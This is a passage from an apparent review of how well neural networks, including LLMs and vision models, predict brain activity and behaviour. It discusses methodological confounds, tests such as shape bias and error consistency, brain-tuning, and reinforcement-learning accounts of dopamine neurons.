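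Guo and colleagues provide evidence that LLM scores reflect more than the timing of the words. They compared LLaMA-2, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2, which has the same size and design but was trained on more Chinese than English. For English listeners, LLaMA-2 had a normalised score of 0.85 and Baichuan2 had 0.59. For Chinese listeners, LLaMA-2 had 0.50 and Baichuan2 had 0.85. Each pair of scores comes from the same recordings of the same story, so word rate and position can't explain why the order reversed. The difference must come from the LLMs, most probably from what they had learned about each language, although they may also divide the text into tokens differently.

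### Activity before a word begins

The evidence that brains represent words in advance has a separate weakness. When a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes", their brain is still responding to "Sherlock" just before "Holmes" begins. A regression could therefore predict this activity from a representation of "Holmes" because the word before "Holmes" is usually "Sherlock", even if the brain predicted nothing.

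In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the same analysis on things that can't predict upcoming words. They first used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to reproduce the two effects Goldstein's group had reported. Representations of a word predicted brain activity from before the word began, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. They then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, and found that representations of a word also predicted the sound from before it began. In two of the three sets of speech, including the recordings Goldstein's group had used, this worked better for words that were easy to guess.

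Goldstein's group had anticipated part of this problem and repeated their analysis after removing every pair of words that occurred more than once. When Schönmann and colleagues did the same, they could still predict the sound. The effects in the sound also remained after a stricter correction, which removed from each word's representation whatever could be predicted from the previous word. In a commentary on the study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls the argument a reductio ad absurdum: if the method finds signs of prediction in a sound wave, finding them in a brain is not good evidence that the brain predicts. The brain may still predict words, but showing that it does will take a different kind of experiment.

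### Telling the right network from the wrong one

Even with contiguous splits, a network can score well for reasons that have little to do with the ability under study. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) examines recordings from a part of monkey visual cortex important for recognising objects. When four networks were given pictures of the same objects the monkeys had seen, from the same angle but against different backgrounds, their scores fell by more than half. The neurons and the networks had both responded to the backgrounds, so the resemblance was real, but much of it wasn't about the objects.

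Fitting weights makes it harder still to tell networks apart. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often the best-scoring network is the right one. Nobody knows which network is right for real people, so they tested this on artificial data generated by a known network. They first fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three photographs was the odd one out. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial judgments, with about as much random variation as people show. Finally, they fitted all 20 networks to the artificial judgments and checked whether the one that had generated them scored highest.

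With 100,000 judgments, which would be a sizeable experiment, the method identified the network that had generated the data less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it was right less than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but its errors were systematic. It repeatedly picked a version of OpenAI's CLIP when another network had generated the data. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate fell to about 70%.

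The problem arises because the fitted weights can change which pictures a network treats as similar. The networks that the fitting changed most were among the hardest to identify. Avitan and Golan could identify the right network more reliably when they allowed less fitting, but then the networks predicted human judgments less well. A researcher who picks the method that gives the best predictions will tend to pick one that distinguishes poorly between theories.

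These were judgments, not brain recordings, and Avitan and Golan say the size of the problem for brain data can't be inferred from them. The real situation is worse in one respect, because the human brain is never one of the candidates, so the best-scoring network may just be the least wrong of them.

Höfling and colleagues found a similar difficulty in brain data when they tested 47 vision networks on fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, had the highest overall scores, but for most brain regions, several networks with quite different designs and training did about equally well. With regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, which left them no room to improve by that standard.

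They therefore devised a stricter test, based on how similar brain regions are to one another. Activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see, resembles activity in some visual regions more than in others. Höfling and colleagues measured this pattern by comparing V1 in one person with every visual region in another, and did the same for the other regions. Each region had its own pattern, which was very similar from person to person. If a layer of a network really resembles V1, it should resemble each of the other regions as much as V1 does.

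None of the networks reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2 did badly for most regions despite its high scores. With regression, it predicted V1 and much later regions about equally well, but a good model of V1 should predict V1 better than later regions, which respond to more complex features. The network has many varied units, and the regression could apparently find some that helped predict each region. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict the brain well without being a good model of how it works.

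In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied a version of the cross-region test and several other strict tests to LLMs, and none passed. In one of the datasets, the patterns from one person's brain also failed the cross-region test when Jia compared them with another person's, so an LLM's failure there tells us little.

### Where LLMs stop resembling the language network

If next-word prediction made LLMs brain-like, further training should keep making them more so. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Language to Cognition* with eight LLMs of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Using copies the developers had saved, they measured each LLM's brain predictivity at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training. Schrimpf was one of the two senior authors, but this time the group held out whole topics or stories.

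Until an LLM had processed about 128 million tokens, it predicted activity in the brain's language network no better than it had with random weights. Its accuracy then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined for the rest of training. Better next-word prediction went with better predictions of brain activity only up to about 2 billion tokens, though the LLMs kept getting better at predicting text after that. Larger LLMs had no reliable advantage when the researchers used the same number of units from each.

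Brain predictivity stopped rising before it reached the noise ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't explain why it stopped. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the language network mainly handles the form of language. During training, brain predictivity followed the LLMs' scores on grammar tests more closely than their scores on world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after brain predictivity levelled off. People may rely on other parts of the brain for knowledge and reasoning, and the study's main comparisons didn't cover those parts. So the LLMs may have stopped becoming more like the language network without becoming less like the brain as a whole.

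The timing also matters for claims about children, because the LLMs' scores began to rise only after roughly as much text as Warstadt and Bowman think a ten-year-old has heard. A study by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues had reported that GPT-2-style networks could predict the brain well after a child-sized amount of training. But it used the passage dataset with shuffled splits, and Hadidi and colleagues' baseline does about as well as a fully trained GPT-2 XL under those conditions with no training text at all. (Networks that go through a small amount of text many times, as in BabyLM, might also do better than these LLMs did after a single pass.)

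With whole topics held out, AlKhamissi and colleagues still found that LLMs with random weights scored about half as high as trained ones. They attribute this to the way a transformer combines information across tokens and marks each token's position. Hadidi and colleagues' results suggest a less interesting explanation. A network that marks positions and combines tokens will also carry information about a sentence's position and length, and in their three datasets this information was enough to explain an untrained network's scores.

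### Shared features and shared computation

Using sound splits and plenty of data, Antonello and Huth (2024) found that the networks best at predicting words were also best at predicting brain recordings. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, they argue that this result doesn't support predictive coding. They recorded five people listening to about five hours of podcast stories each, and tested 97 sets of features taken from the layers of various language networks. How well a set predicted the next word correlated at 0.85 with how well it predicted the brain recordings.

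They then measured how generally useful each set's information about language was by scoring how much the set revealed about the other 96. This score correlated with brain predictivity at 0.86. Finally, they scored the sets on how well they predicted the internal activity of a network that translates English into German, and this score correlated with brain predictivity at 0.78. The reasoning that led from next-word prediction to predictive coding would also imply that the brain's goal in listening to English is to translate it into German, but none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

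Antonello and Huth's explanation is that predicting words, translating and understanding speech require much of the same information, such as parts of speech, topics, and which person "she" refers to. A network trained on any sufficiently demanding language task has to learn these features, and they help to predict activity in a brain that also represents them. This explanation only requires the network and the brain to share features, whereas predictive coding claims that the brain shares a computation with LLMs, in which both produce predictions and learn from their errors. Sharing that computation would lead to shared features, but these can also arise without it, so inferring the computation from the features is the kind of fallacy that Guest and Martin describe.

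A comparison within a single LLM supports this explanation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the later ones are better at predicting the next word, but the ninth layer predicted brain recordings best. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth explained nothing more anywhere in the cortex. If the brain represented predictions of the next word, some part of it should resemble the twelfth layer. A defender of predictive coding could reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than particular words, or that fMRI is too coarse to detect the predictions. Antonello and Huth accept both possibilities, and regard their results as removing evidence for predictive coding, not as evidence against it.

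The distinction also limits what higher scores could show. A weighted sum can show that a layer and a brain region carry similar information, but not how either obtained that information or uses it. In his 2026 commentary, Antonello recommends adding experiments that test causes, because even a very accurate encoding model shows only a correlation. Researchers can move toward such tests by choosing stimuli on which rival networks differ, or by removing a feature from a network to see whether it then predicts brain recordings less accurately.

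## Changing the stimulus or the network to test for shared features

In ordinary photographs, anything with the outline of a cat also has a cat's fur. A network that recognised cats only by their fur would give the same answers as a person who went by the outline, and its activity might also predict that person's brain activity. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, but an experimenter can do so by separating the two features, for example by filling a cat's outline with the texture of elephant skin. In the notation of the transportability formula, this sets do(texture = elephant) while the shape stays the same, so recognition by shape and recognition by texture now predict different answers.

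Experimenters can also leave the stimulus alone and change the network, for example by removing a feature that may explain its brain predictivity.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the cat experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, answers matched the shape 22.1% of the time. People and networks had both recognised almost all the original objects and textures, so their accuracy on normal pictures did not reveal this difference.

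Researchers call this percentage shape bias. To find out where the network's preference came from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what an object was. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so its preference for texture must have come largely from the original training images. Later researchers increased shape bias in other ways, such as using language to guide training (*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, 2026) and imitating the development of children's vision (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, 2025).

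Shape bias is a crude measure because it ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network identifying 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one identifying 80% and 20%. They also found that people agreed with one another much less about the textures in these pictures than about the shapes, so people may have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted images did.

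These flaws probably can't explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points, especially as the networks were also much worse than people at recognising silhouettes. But a small difference in shape bias between two networks may reveal little about how they recognise objects.

### Shared mistakes

A network could also match people's accuracy while failing on different images. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure of this called error consistency. Two observers who are usually right will agree on most images by chance, so the measure corrects for that:

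κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, a person and a network agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each gets 80% of images right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement would be 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The 2020 study found that networks with quite different designs tended to fail on the same images, but their errors overlapped with people's at a rate little above chance.

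These figures from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) show that newer networks are closer to people. The accuracy column covers images that experimenters had distorted or otherwise altered.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
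| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Imagen generates pictures from text, but researchers can also use it to classify pictures. Its human-like scores had suggested that learning to generate images makes a network see more like people do, and perhaps that the human visual system works in a similar way. But Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and could also explain the scores. Wolff and colleagues tested this by blurring the images they gave to OpenCLIP, which does not generate pictures. Without further training, OpenCLIP's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, higher than Imagen's.

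The human eye and early visual processing also lose fine detail, particularly when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, as it did in these experiments. The blur that worked best was close to the loss measured in people. The experiment changed OpenCLIP and not Imagen, so it shows that blurring is enough to produce the resemblance, but it doesn't rule out that generating images also contributes.

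Error consistency becomes harder to interpret as networks become more accurate than people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision networks now match or beat people on distorted images. A network that made no mistakes couldn't share any with people, and Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible consistency on their test falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Some of the remaining gap in consistency may therefore reflect the networks' higher accuracy.

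A few of the newest systems combine high accuracy with humanlike errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 systems, 23 of them commercial, on silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four had errors that matched people's as well as people's matched one another's. Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM that also accepts images, had the closest match. The test used only 80 images and ten observers, so the ranking is uncertain.

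Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found no such match in a larger set of distorted photographs. People's errors agreed more with other people's errors than with those of any network tested, though networks trained on both images and text came closest overall. Xu and colleagues also grouped the distortions by how much they impaired people. Under the most severe distortions, people could only guess and their errors hardly agreed with one another's, so a network's failure to match them there is uninformative.

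### Images that only a network recognises

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look the same colour. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity that a natural image produced in one layer, then adjusted a different image until it produced the same activity. The later layers receive only that activity, so the network classifies both images the same way. If human vision relied on the same information as that layer, people should recognise the object in both images too.

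*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the results. People could make some sense of metamers from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and people's guesses about them were close to chance. The same happened with spoken words and networks that process sound. The researchers also tried several changes to training. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny input alterations designed to mislead it, helped most, but no method eliminated the difference between networks and people.

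When people failed to recognise a network's metamer, other networks tended to fail too. Each network apparently ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) created single images that each matched the late layers of several networks. People could recognise some of these images, but not the late-layer metamers made from single networks. A researcher looking for features that networks share with people may therefore do better to study what several networks have in common.

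### The dispute over prediction scores

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more general criticism in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which appeared with 29 commentaries in 2023. Researchers often called networks the best models of human vision because networks predicted people's errors and brain activity better than anything else. But the comparisons mostly used image sets that had not been varied to test a hypothesis, so a network could predict well by using features that people don't use. Psychologists have long run experiments that vary one feature at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argued that networks accounted for almost none of the results. They wanted researchers to judge networks by such experiments instead of competing for the best prediction score. One commentary, *Neural networks, AI, and the goals of modeling* (2023), agrees and criticises the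 field for confusing prediction with explanation.

Other commentators thought Bowers and colleagues were asking for the wrong kind of model. Bradley Love and Robert Mok replied that a model of object recognition must first recognise objects. Small models that each reproduce a few laboratory findings often can't do this, and a checklist of findings isn't a theory of vision. James DiCarlo and colleagues also insisted on models that can process real images, but were willing to add controlled experiments to the common tests researchers use to compare models.

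Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, ResNet-50's preference for texture counts against it as a model of human vision, but not against every possible network. Wichmann, Geirhos and Simon Kornblith added that networks change quickly, so their current limitations often disappear.

The newer scores for shape bias and distorted images support that last reply, though error consistency has improved more slowly. Golan and colleagues are also right that one network's failure doesn't refute the others. By the same standard, one network's high brain predictivity can't support a claim about networks in general.

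DiCarlo and colleagues' proposal would address much of Bowers's criticism if researchers don't reduce the results to a single average. Athreya and Malladi tested their 45 systems on four visual grouping tasks, such as picking the odd one out among three colours. The correlations between rankings on different tasks ranged from only 0.15 to 0.62, so a system that resembled people on one task could differ from them on another.

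### Stimuli that drive a brain

Prediction is a stricter test when researchers use a network to design a new stimulus and then check whether it has the intended effect on a brain. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo did this with monkeys. They recorded from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, while the monkeys looked at natural images. They then fitted a regression that predicted the activity at each recording site from a network's activity, and worked backwards through the network, adjusting an image's pixels to increase the predicted activity at a chosen site.

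The resulting images looked like abstract textures. At a typical site, they raised activity to about 40% above the highest level the natural images had produced. Bashivan and colleagues also tried to activate one site while keeping activity low at neighbouring sites. This was harder because neighbouring sites often respond to similar things, and the researchers only partly succeeded.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied a similar method to the human language network in 2024. Five people read 1,000 varied sentences in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the strength of each response from GPT-2 XL's activity. They used it to search about 1.8 million other sentences for those that should produce especially strong or weak responses, and showed these to new participants. The sentences chosen to drive the network produced responses about 86% stronger than the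 average for the original sentences, and those chosen to suppress it produced responses about 98% weaker. Plain sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced weak responses, while sentences with odd grammar or unexpected meanings produced strong ones.

Both experiments are better evidence than a high score on ordinary held-out data. The monkey experiment used images unlike any in the original recordings, which lacked many of the relationships between features found in photographs. A regression that relied only on those relationships would probably have failed. The language experiment's results also held for new people, so the regression had not just learned the peculiarities of five brains.

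But accurate control doesn't require a correct account of the mechanism. A driver can control a car's speed with the pedal while being wrong about how the engine works. The control also depended on regressions fitted to brain data, and a different network might have worked just as well.

Another limitation of the language experiment is that the selected sentences differed in many ways at once. Tuckute and colleagues found that the language network's response depended strongly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was, so a much simpler measure of surprise might have selected many of the same sentences. The experiment helped identify what makes the network respond strongly, but it did not show that the brain processes those sentences as GPT-2 XL does.

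### Removing word length

Text-only LLMs can predict activity in the auditory cortex, even though they have never processed sound. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, traced this to simple features of the text. Longer written words usually contain more sounds, so an LLM that represents the number of letters in a word also carries information about how much sound the listener hears.

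The researchers used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. To remove a feature such as the number of letters in each two-second stretch, they fitted a regression that predicted the LLM's activity from the feature, then subtracted the prediction:

remaining activity = W − Lθ,

where W is the original activity, L is the feature and θ is the set of fitted weights. They then tested how well the remaining activity predicted the brain recordings.

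Toneva (2026) writes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that when her group removed word length from an LLM, its ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished". Oota and colleagues, including Toneva, reported smaller effects for any single feature. Removing the number of letters reduced predictions in early auditory regions by more than 30%, and removing the number of words reduced them by more than 25%. But the researchers attributed almost all of the LLMs' success in those regions to simple features of the text.

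After Oota and colleagues removed simple features of text and sound, LLMs kept most of their ability to predict activity in the regions that process language at a later stage. Networks trained on speech still predicted activity in early auditory regions fairly well, but their predictions in the later language regions fell to chance. A network that processes sound is therefore not necessarily a better model of how people understand speech.

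Subtracting the number of letters also subtracts part of anything that varies with it, including the number of sounds and how fast the speaker is talking, so the result can't show that word length is the only cause. The researchers changed only their recording of the LLM's activity, not the LLM itself. They learned which information the brain predictions depended on, but not whether the LLM uses that information to process text.

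Toneva adds that her group recognised the false resemblance only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In less familiar regions, researchers may not know which features to remove, which is another form of the extrapolator's circle.

### Making an LLM less brain-like

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) retrained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama so that their activity would predict brain recordings poorly while they remained good at predicting text. The recordings came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories.

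Merlin and Toneva added a component that learned to predict the brain recordings from the LLM's activity. Training normally adjusts a network to help such a component succeed, but they reversed that signal, so the LLM learned to remove the information the component needed from its activity. Another part of the training preserved the LLM's ability to predict words. As a control, they applied the same procedure to recordings in shuffled order, so that the brain activity no longer corresponded to the text.

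They then used more than 200 sets of problems to test how much information about grammar, meaning and other aspects of language they could extract from the LLMs' activity. Overall, the brain-misaligned LLMs did significantly worse than the controls. The results for BERT and Llama were significant with both sets of recordings. GPT-2's result narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* and was inconsistent with the spoken stories, where the intervention had also been less effective. Averaged over all the LLMs and recordings, the differences for individual areas of language, such as grammar, were not significant.

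Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that brain predictivity is necessary for LLMs to keep their linguistic competence. Recordings of people reading contain information about grammar and meaning, so training an LLM to remove whatever predicts those recordings will probably remove some of its information about grammar and meaning too. The LLM may then do worse on language tests even if the brain processes language quite differently from the way it does. Antonello and Huth's explanation in terms of shared features would also predict this result.

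The shuffled recordings can't show whether the damage to the LLM's performance depends on something specific to brains, because they contain no consistent information about the text for the LLM to lose. A more informative control would make an LLM worse at predicting something else rich in linguistic information, such as the activity of a translation network. If that damaged its performance equally, the effect would not be specific to brains.

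### Tuning networks on brain data

Toneva also recommends the reverse intervention, brain-tuning, which means training a network further so that it predicts brain recordings better. Engineers built today's networks for practical purposes, so she sees no reason to settle for their existing resemblance to the brain. She treats such a network as a model organism that neuroscientists can alter to make it a better stand-in for the brain before they examine how it works.

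In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), brain-tuning made two of three families of speech networks better at predicting activity in brain regions that process meaning. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, then trained networks on brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned networks predicted activity in language regions up to 50% better than the originals. For people whose recordings weren't used in the tuning, the tuned networks needed about a fifth as much data to match the originals' best performance. The improvement also carried over to a new story and a different group of listeners.

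That makes brain-tuning useful for predicting how new people's brains will respond. But when a network trained only on text or sound predicts the brain, the match is some evidence that the two arrived at similar features independently. Brain-tuning weakens that evidence, since the network then predicts the brain partly because researchers trained it to. Its success with new people shows that it learned something common to many brains, but not that it computes its predictions the way a brain does.

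A network that predicts brain activity better overall may not resemble the brain more closely in every region. In Moussa and Toneva's study, predictions for the auditory cortex became slightly worse after tuning on brain data, perhaps because the much larger language regions dominated the training. The tuned networks improved at tasks such as identifying speech sounds, but only to about the level of networks tuned on an LLM's activity instead. Brain data can therefore improve a speech network in ways that other data can too.

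*RABBiT* (2026) uses a brain-tuned network as a simulated subject. The researchers played it normal speech and unintelligible versions of the same speech to locate its equivalent of the brain's language network, as they might with a person in a scanner. They found that its internal representations of brain regions followed the order in which the brain processes speech, from primary auditory cortex to higher language areas, though nobody had given it that order. However, the network was trained on recordings from brains organised that way, so it may have learned the order from similarities between regions in those recordings without processing speech in those stages itself.

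Toneva hopes to examine the inner workings of tuned networks and find features of speech that neuroscientists haven't yet identified. Researchers could then choose sounds that differ only in one of those features and test whether people's auditory cortex responds to the difference.

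## Learning algorithms tested against neurons and memory

A trained network may have thousands of features that could resemble something in a brain, but its learning rule can often be written in one line. Researchers can work out what the rule implies for individual neurons, then check by recording from neurons in animals. The best-known success concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain neurons deep in the brain release in response to rewards.

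### Reward prediction error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, such as points in a game, and it often arrives long after the action that earned it. A rat in a maze has the same difficulty when it reaches a dead end and has to work out which turn, many steps earlier, was the mistake.

In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a method for this, temporal-difference (TD) learning. The program keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward will follow each situation, or state, s. When it moves to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it calculates

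δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This δ is the reward prediction error. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the estimate, so the program raises V(s). If δ is negative, it lowers V(s). The program can learn before it reaches the end of the maze, because moving to a more or less promising state already produces an error.

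Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice (r = 1) shortly after a light comes on. The light comes on at unpredictable times, and γ is 1 for simplicity.

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst of activity |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst of activity |
| Juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
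| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Activity drops |

The last column shows what Wolfram Schultz's group had recorded in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that TD learning accounts for every row. The drop in activity is especially striking because it came more than a second after the light, exactly when the juice was due, with no other cue at that moment.

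Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) developed the theory partly to explain recordings that Schultz's group had published between 1990 and 1993, so the match was not a prediction. Experiments on animal learning had also helped inspire the algorithm. Psychologists knew, for example, that a rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The food is no longer surprising, so there is no error to learn from. AI researchers had borrowed this idea from psychology before neuroscientists applied it to the brain, which makes the resemblance less of a coincidence.

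The theory did make new predictions. If one light reliably comes before a second light and then juice, the neurons should respond only to the first light, and their activity should drop if the second fails to appear. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, Hollerman and Schultz (1998) tested what happens when the timing of a reward changes. Juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst, as the theory predicts. When it came late, activity also dropped at the usual time. But the simplest version of TD learning also predicts a drop at the usual time after early juice, and the neurons didn't show one. Theorists could fix this by assuming that early juice ends the monkey's wait, because the formula for δ doesn't specify how the brain represents time.

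### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The 1997 theory has a single δ, and Schultz and colleagues described the neurons' responses as "relatively homogeneous". In 2017, AI research gave neuroscientists a reason to look for differences among the neurons. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, of the AI company DeepMind, found that programs played Atari video games better if they learned the whole range of rewards that might follow, not only the average, a method called distributional reinforcement learning.

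In one version, many units each make their own estimate, and they give different weights to positive and negative errors. Suppose a reward is either 10 or 0, with equal odds, and a unit gives positive errors a weight of τ and negative errors a weight of 1 − τ. Its estimate V stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward corrections balance:

½ τ(10 − V) = ½ (1 − τ)V, so V = 10τ.

Units that weight positive errors at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 therefore settle at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If the reward were always 5, all three would settle at 5. The spread of the estimates distinguishes a gamble from a certain reward, which an average can't do.

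Suppose these units, after learning about the gamble, receive a reward of 5. The pessimistic unit has an error of +2.5, the middle one has none, and the optimistic one has an error of −2.5. If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should excite some of them and inhibit others. Under the standard theory, all of them should switch from inhibition to excitation at the same reward size.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this with recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. Some neurons switched between the two smallest rewards, and others between the two largest. A neuron's switching point in half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half, so the differences were not just random noise. The theory also implies that optimistic neurons respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, and they did. Simulated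 neurons that differed only by a fixed bias showed the opposite relationship.

The recordings already existed, and an earlier study had used them to argue that dopamine neurons share a common response function. So nobody collected the data with the new theory in mind, but the researchers still had choices about how to analyse them. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported that neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex show a similar pattern, differing in optimism and in how fast they learn from positive and negative errors.

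Two experiments that *Nature* published in 2025 tested the idea on new recordings. In one, *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) taught mice that some odours meant no water, some meant 4 microlitres, and some meant either 2 or 6 with equal odds. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and the variable reward, so their behaviour showed no preference. The researchers recorded from nearly 14,000 neurons in the striatum, the main region that receives dopamine. Activity differed most between odours that predicted water and odours that didn't, but it also differed between the fixed and the variable reward. A program that learned to tell these two kinds of reward apart from neural activity for one pair of odours could also do so for another pair.

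The researchers also destroyed many of the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain in five of the mice before training them. The striatum on that side still distinguished reward from no reward, but was worse at distinguishing fixed rewards from variable ones. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause. They also activated and silenced two types of striatal cell, which their version of the theory assigns to the upper and lower ends of the range of rewards. The resulting changes in licking best fitted that version and a close relative that uses a different mathematical summary of the range, so the experiment supports the general idea but doesn't settle which algorithm the brain uses.

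The other experiment concerned timing. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) covers 43 identified dopamine neurons in six mice. The neurons differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards and in how they responded to the size of a reward. Sousa (2024), a thesis on the same research, reports that 450 milliseconds of their activity was enough to work out how large a reward might be and when it might come. In this case, theorists had extended an algorithm from AI in a way that suited the animals' problem.

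### A rival account of dopamine

All of this assumes that dopamine carries a prediction error. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory disputes that. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals mostly learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal looks back for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. It can then calculate a forward prediction by Bayes' theorem:

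P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

In this account, which Jeong and colleagues call ANCCR, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning. ANCCR reproduces many of the classic results, so they designed eleven tests on which it and TD learning differ. In one, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds. A prediction error is largest when a reward is completely unexpected. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, the response should have started high and fallen slightly, but it rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed to learn that sugar was good. The researchers concluded that dopamine conveys causal associations rather than prediction errors.

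Naoshige Uchida's laboratory, which had supplied the recordings for the 2020 study, responded with a test that ANCCR failed. In *The role of prospective contingency in the control of behavior*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2024) taught mice that an odour brought water 75% of the time. They then gave some mice extra water without warning and others the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, only half of the rewards now followed the original odour, so if mice learned by looking back from the reward, the association should have weakened equally. But licking and the dopamine response to the original odour fell only in the mice whose extra water came without warning.

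TD learning can explain this, because unannounced water makes the time between odours more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. But the explanation depends on how the brain represents that time. A version of TD learning that did not represent it predicted no change in either group, and a version that divided it into many small steps predicted a fall in both. Qian and colleagues found a representation that matched the results, and the choice looks less arbitrary because recurrent networks trained by TD learning developed a similar one without being given it.

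In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice with either one or ten minutes between a reward and the next cue. The first group needed 94 pairings of cue and reward to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. In TD learning, the researcher chooses how much is learned from each pairing, so the theory didn't predict this tenfold difference, which ANCCR explains naturally.

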